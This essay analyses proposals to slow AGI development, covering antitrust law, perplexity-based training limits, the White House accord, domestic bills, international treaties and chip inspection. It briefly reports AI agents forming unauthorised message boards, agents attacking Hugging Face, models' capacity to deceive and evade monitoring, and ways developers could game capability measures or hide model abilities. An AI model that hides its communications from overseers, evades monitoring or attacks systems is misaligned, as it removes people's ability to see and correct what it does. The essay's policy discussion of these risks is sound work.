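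Antitrust authorities have acted against companies that agreed to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements left the public with dirtier air, whereas AI companies would argue that an agreement to slow AGI development makes the public safer.

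American courts may not accept that argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court would not consider whether competition was dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei's view that commercial competition worsens the dangers of AI is close to the engineers' argument. Companies would do better to argue that shared standards help the market, for instance by letting customers trust AI agents with more work.

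In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how cooperation on AI safety might conflict with European competition law, and thought that careful design could reduce the conflict. One of their examples was OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first.

### The subscribers' suit and the waiver

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would under competition, making subscriptions worth less. They rely mainly on the endorsements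 of 12 September. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also trace the plan to the employees' July statement.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Rivals that merely behave alike do not break the law, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement. Four leaders who publicly approve of the same essay have done more than behave alike, but they have not obviously promised each other anything about speed. Amodei and Altman did promise that day to admit outside evaluators, but that doesn't delay any model.

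The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $240 a year each and an agreement makes their subscriptions worth 5% less. Together they lose $600 million a year. Antitrust plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, so the companies would owe $1.8 billion for each year of the agreement. Anthropic alone took in that much every ten days in the third quarter, and a company that expected to make tens of billions from a joint slowdown could easily afford it. Prosecution is a stronger deterrent, because executives who join a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years.

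These plaintiffs do not sound like accelerationists, since their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules or an exemption. But a developer in a stag hunt races when it cannot count on the others to slow down too, so the only voluntary slowing the plaintiffs would allow, by one company alone, is the kind companies are least likely to do.

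Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, and in his September essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. Both can be right, because companies can probably exchange test results and monitoring methods under present law, especially if they publish them, but a promise to rivals not to train a model beyond a certain level is legally much riskier.

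A waiver from the Justice Department would not fully protect the companies either, because subscribers could still sue even if the department promised not to prosecute. Congress can grant an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. Using the Act this way would require a president who wanted AI to slow down. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and, Fortune reports, described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

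### Perplexity as a common limit

OpenAI proposed common limits in November without waiting for an antitrust exemption. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, which the company had kept private, and admitted that they would help competitors see where it stood. The scores are given as loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. A limit would have to be precise, because a fairly small change in the score separates an early chatbot from a system that can do original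 mathematics.

An agreement to limit pretraining loss would also have to account for how fast loss is falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If developers set a limit 0.02 below today's lowest loss, they would reach it in about eleven months at the old rate but in about seven weeks at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the acceleration may be partly an illusion, because OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this.

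Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November uses the same measure. Constantin reports that it would require safeguards before each increase in capability and let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They did not specify who would check compliance, what the penalties would be, or what the first limit would be, except that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal is easy to endorse because it is vague enough for every company to expect the eventual limit to suit it.

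Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why he would not rely on loss alone. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists some of his figures. The last column is Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
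| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit would have missed most of that period's progress.

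A limit on perplexity would still slow development somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared openly released models that had equal perplexity and found that their capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall. If that also held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take up to about 23 months under a limit, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. The estimate could easily overstate the slowdown, because developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Kaplan fears that this would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

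Developers could also cheat on the measure itself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign every Z in the test a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. That is the worst possible score, yet the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Honest companies could also cause confusion, for example by training a model to predict several fragments at a time instead of one.

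Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think that a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more about an overhang of unused better training methods, which a company could use all at once if it left the agreement, or a rival could steal. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods, though compliance with that limit would be much harder to check than a test score.

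Pachocki had never proposed perplexity as the only measure, and had himself raised the problem of progress outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to add measures of overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what people fear about recursive self-improvement. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also thinks AI's share of research and developers' ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance. The two companies seem to disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits.

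### The White House accord

The companies had already signed one agreement by then. On 29 September Trump and six business leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. It asks for four layers of control:

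1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

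These are sensible precautions. A company that followed them carefully might have discovered unauthorised message boards among its agents sooner than OpenAI did. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start". It also doesn't limit speed, so a developer could comply with all four layers and train its next model twice as fast. That may be why Huang, who opposes slowing, could sign it.

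The accord may be more useful for its promise to meet regularly and set common standards. Altman linked this promise to perplexity in November, when he said that discussing the measure could further the accord's goals. So the companies have a forum in which they could negotiate limits, with the president's blessing, though that would not stop a subscriber from suing them over the result.

### Whether an agreement would hold

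Economists have found that cartels last longer when they have few members, can detect breaches quickly, can punish them, and face little competition from outsiders. An agreement to slow AI would need much the same conditions, even if its members had better motives.

An agreement between companies to slow AGI development would have few members. Five of the accord's six signatories develop frontier models, and their leaders can negotiate in one room. That is far easier than getting thousands of oil and coal companies to agree.

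Breaches would be harder to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the two companies' scores fall but not the scores themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. Embedded evaluators could check what a company is training, as long as the company kept letting them in. But for now, a developer could break a promise about training and go unnoticed by its rivals for months.

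Punishment is the weakest part of such an agreement. If one company cheats, the obvious response is for the others to start racing again. In the example of the five developers, cheating brings in an extra $34 billion in the first year. If the others notice after a year and resume racing, the cheat loses $40 billion a year from then on. Cheating is therefore a bad bargain if competition will last another decade, but can be a good one if it may end soon. For a company that values a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents today, cheating is profitable once the chance that the contest ends for good in any given year is above about 49%. The threat of punishment therefore weakens as AI approaches superintelligence, because the contest is more likely to end then, and that is also when restraint matters most.

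A return to racing would also endanger the companies that used it to punish a cheat. When Saudi Arabia tired of other oil exporters' cheating in the 1980s, it flooded the market and lost money. AI developers that punished a cheat by abandoning their own precautions might lose much more than money, so a cheat might guess that they would rather forgive the cheating.

Companies could instead each deposit $40 billion and forfeit it if they broke the agreement, which would cancel the gain from cheating in the example. But they would need a court to enforce the forfeit, and courts generally do not enforce contracts that break antitrust law. An exemption would therefore let the companies make enforceable promises to each other, as well as protect them from lawsuits.

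A slowdown would also attract new competitors. Suppose a sixth developer, as able as the others, could enter the $500 billion market. If the five were racing, it could expect a profit of at most about $6 billion, and the cost of building data centres and hiring a team would probably deter it. If the five had each cut their training budgets to $40 billion, it could expect about $68 billion. The companies might persuade one newcomer to join their agreement, but the higher profits would then attract another. Chinese developers have an even stronger reason to stay out of the agreement, since their government wants them to catch up, and an agreement among American companies gives them no reason to stop trying.

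## Laws and treaties that would bind every developer

A law avoids the main weaknesses of an agreement between AI companies. Courts can enforce it, it binds new companies too, and no company risks an antitrust suit by obeying it. Pause advocates therefore answer the infeasibility argument by pointing out that companies' incentives depend on the rules. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that are free to continue, and a limit on every company would remove most of that disadvantage.

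Amodei agrees on this point. He has warned that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, however careful the others were (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic recently put itself at some disadvantage by acting alone. It delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, which gave its rivals two months to catch up. If a regulator had ordered every developer to wait, Anthropic would have lost much less.

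### How rules change what racing pays

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing gives developer A one point more than slowing, whether developer B races or slows. A penalty of more than one point for racing reverses this. With a penalty of 1.5 points, racing gives A half a point less than slowing in both cases, so A no longer has to trust B. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed two points.

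A ban with penalties works this way. A licence requirement makes a developer get approval before it trains or releases a model. This mainly reduces the payoff for racing while a rival slows, because a company that finishes first still has to wait. A cap on computing power reduces the same payoff by stopping a developer from getting ahead with a larger training run. Liability makes a developer treat more of the public's losses as its own, but only up to what the company is worth.

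A tax on training could slow every developer without forbidding anything. In the earlier example, five developers each spent $80 billion on training to compete for a $500 billion market. If they had to pay a dollar of tax for every dollar they spent on training, each would do best to spend $40 billion. If the five instead agreed among themselves to make the same cut, each would be tempted to cheat. The tax would remove that temptation because spending more would lower a developer's profit. Each would still make its original profit of $20 billion, and the government would collect $200 billion. However, a developer in a country without the tax would gain an advantage.

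Some taxes on AI companies would not slow them. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest of these companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A company would owe the same amount however much it later spent on training, so the tax would hardly affect its decision to build another model.

### Two proposals in Washington

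Amodei's outline for a law has five parts. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making developers wait before a much more capable model could help build the next one. The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

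Under this plan the government could block training and internal use as well as sales, which goes further than the power to block unsafe models that Anthropic requested in September. The plan would cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, most of which ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Stanton reports that Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined procedure, so that they cannot block a model secretly or on a whim. To protect America's lead, Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips and chip-making equipment and stop Chinese developers from renting data centres remotely.

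Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill on 23 September. It would immediately pause work on AI systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release (Roll Call 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

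Under this bill, companies could not train their largest models until the agency had finished writing its rules. Even companies that dislike regulation, which normally gain when an agency is slow, would therefore want a working regulator soon, though presumably a lenient one. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by holding up appointments.

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. AI that matches people is AGI in the usual sense, so the bill would probably ban AGI too. It would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, which Roll Call says include deceiving people. Models can already do that, so the department would have to decide how capable of deception a system must be to be banned.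 People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January, and the new Democratic majority would have to start again. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised to make AI a top priority. The experts Stanton interviewed disagreed about what would happen next. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any regulation of AI, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

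### Treaties that would stop development everywhere

A national law cannot stop developers abroad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has therefore published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

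The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers could continue training existing models, but only with up to 10²³ operations. Unlike a limit on pretraining loss, these limits cover reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have banned it, but the Sanders bill would not have.

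The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each had a veto. Inspectors from both countries would be present at the data centre before any run that needed approval, and either country could refuse the run. The inspectors would also check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, because the treaty restricts research into better ones. The limits would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. One sign would be that researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years. Scher and colleagues think reaching that point might take decades.

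They concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's technological lead and create powers that governments could abuse. They answer the last objection by arguing that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This is a fair comparison if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to worry about governments abusing their inspection powers.

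PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty to ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can show that these systems are safe and that democratic control over them is possible. Many companies have already passed that level, so existing models would be more capable than any that developers could lawfully train. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London group ControlAI, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions that could manage it. A fixed period avoids arguments about whether anyone has met the condition for ending the ban, but it could expire before researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.

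### A request for a court order

Some campaigners have asked a judge to act before Congress does. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). They want the court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They also want to stop AI systems from researching more capable ones on their own (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

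The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and AGI development among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. The plaintiffs also object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable", an idea behind much of the infeasibility argument.

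An order would bind all five companies at once without any agreement between them, so it would remove their antitrust problem and much of their need to trust one another. But a state judge cannot bind Chinese developers. The judge would also have to decide what counts as a more capable model and identify a law that forbids building one, even though California's governor vetoed a much milder limit in 2024. When the news broke, the companies had not responded and no court had ruled.

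The plaintiffs include the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head, Brendan Steinhauser, had called for "a more measured approach" than the Sanders bill only seven weeks earlier. The complaint also quotes executives' warnings about catastrophic harm. If these warnings help the plaintiffs win, company lawyers may advise executives to stop making them, and the public would learn less about the danger.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it restricts | Enforcer | End |
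|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | A new frontier model | Training, internal use, release and rate of progress | US government, with licensed testers | When Congress changes it |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | 10²⁵ operations | Work on advanced AI | New federal department | When the department has staff and rules |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Human-level ability across many tasks | Development and release | New federal department | Never |
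| MIRI's treaty | 10²⁴ operations | Training and research | United States and China | When AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| PauseAI's treaty | Greater power than GPT-4 | Training | International agency | When developers can show safety and democratic control is possible |
| ControlAI's plan | Progress toward superintelligence | Development | Governments, then international bodies | After 20 years |
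| Non-profits' suit | Greater capability than present models | Development, release and research by AI | California court | When the court lifts its order |

### How inspectors would find the chips

Limits on training are enforceable mainly because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Enforcement could follow the chips from the factory to the data centre:

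1. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells a few dozen a year, so governments can keep track of where each one goes.
2. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Inspectors at its factories could record every chip that leaves.
3. Sellers and owners would report each sale or move to a register, and customs officers would look for smuggled chips.
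4. Intelligence agencies would look for unregistered data centres through satellite images, electricity use and purchases of cooling equipment.
5. Inspectors at each registered site would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The table shows why the limit is so low. It assumes that the chips run at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that 16 of them cost $500,000, and that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

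| H100 chips | Cost | Power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 22 kilowatts | 4 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts | 23 days | 8 months |
| 20,000 | $625 million | 28 megawatts | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 megawatts | 6 hours | 2 days |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes, so nobody could hide it for long. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much as a large office building. The threshold in the Sanders bill is therefore much easier to enforce than the one in the treaty, at least with chips of this kind. Newer chips are faster, so a violator would need fewer of them.

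Taiwan's position is a diplomatic problem because China claims the island and would object to any treaty that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent that international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Checking how people use the chips is harder than counting them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do it. One relies on security features built into the chips and two on separate devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, for example through programmes that reward whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch the violation. But engineers had yet to build or properly test many of these devices, so at first inspectors would need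 regular physical access, which MIRI's draft gives them.

### Where the checks could fail

Better algorithms weaken every limit on operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third every year. At that rate, a model that 16 chips would need four years to train would take them about 54 days three years later. The Sanders bill's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ in about 25 months to keep covering equally capable models. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

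This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. It assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to improve frontier AI, so governments could interview them and encourage them to report violations. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. A project with 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for the year (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007), but one with 20 people would have about an 82% chance. As AI takes over more research, secret projects will need fewer people, so whistleblowers will become a weaker safeguard.

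Developers could also spread their training over many small sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on groups of eight H100s on three continents. The training took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, enough to require approval under the treaty, but no single group was large enough to require monitoring. The treaty covers this case because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were working together. A run a hundred times larger would need many more sites, and more people would probably know about it.

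Controls on new chips don't cover chips that people already own. Suppose the world has 20 million chips as powerful as an H100 and inspectors account for 99.9% of them. The missing 20,000 could carry out about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, roughly 15 times as many as outside researchers think GPT-4 took to train. The inspectors' success therefore depends on the number of chips they miss, even if that is a tiny share of the total. Voluntary registration would not be enough, because Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

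A government can hide a project better than a company can. It can put a data centre inside a military base, power it from its own plant and imprison employees who talk. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this might change as governments recognised the geopolitical importance of superintelligence. China may also become less dependent on foreign chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet made working chips.

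Even perfect inspection would not stop a country from leaving the treaty. With a million H100s, it could expel the inspectors and complete a run a thousand times the limit in about 23 days. Other countries could impose sanctions, and the treaty would also allow them to disrupt the project. But a threat to attack data centres in the United States or China would be hard to believe, since both have nuclear weapons. Destroying most of the chips would give other countries years of warning instead of weeks, but everyone would lose much of the use of existing AI.

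Limits on training also do little about dangerous models that already exist. Once AI can do most AI research, people can make progress by running it, so inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. MIRI's plan was meant to stop development before then. OpenAI's automated research intern already does some AI research, so there may be much less time to adopt such a treaty than when MIRI published its plan.

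### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

The two governments did discuss AI in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Economic officials met beforehand in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The presidents then agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises.

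ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Both say their dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither mentions a limit.

An incident channel could still be valuable. If AI agents from an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The two governments could also use the channel to practice sharing embarrassing information, as inspections would require. The staged version of MIRI's plan starts with measures like this. But a government that promises to report accidents can still develop AI as fast as it likes.

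Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). He had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these statements includes a limit on AI's capabilities or a proposal for a pause. Two weeks before the summit, when American executives were calling for a slower pace, Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was changing their mind in the same way.

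Trump is less open to a treaty than Xi is in public. Speaking to the United Nations days before the summit, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins at superintelligence "wins". Some members of Congress favor an agreement with China. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for one on "basic inspections and safety standards". Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

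### What governments would accept

The US government could enforce a limit on its own developers fairly soon. There are only a handful, they use large data centres, and several have agreed to admit evaluators. In June the government removed Anthropic's best models from the market, which showed that it already has some power to stop a release. But the president doesn't want to slow development, and too few members of Congress would vote to override his veto.

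A treaty is more demanding, both technically and politically. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their plan was technically sufficient, but admitted that the political will for it did not exist. The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors veto American training runs, and China would have to let American inspectors into data centres that its armed forces might use. Governments sometimes accept inspection rules without using them. Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has let any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but by 2025 no member had done so.

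Negotiations can also take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on nuclear weapons on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher in far less time than that. A simple agreement between two countries could come faster, especially after a frightening incident, and governments could develop ways to inspect data centres before agreeing on any limit.

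AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. American rules would give inspectors experience with American companies and show China that the United States was willing to restrain itself. The main objection, which Casar says some in the technology industry have raised, is that a compulsory American pause without a treaty would help China. This objection is weaker against a limit that uses up only part of America's lead, and weaker still if Chinese developers slow down when they have less to copy.
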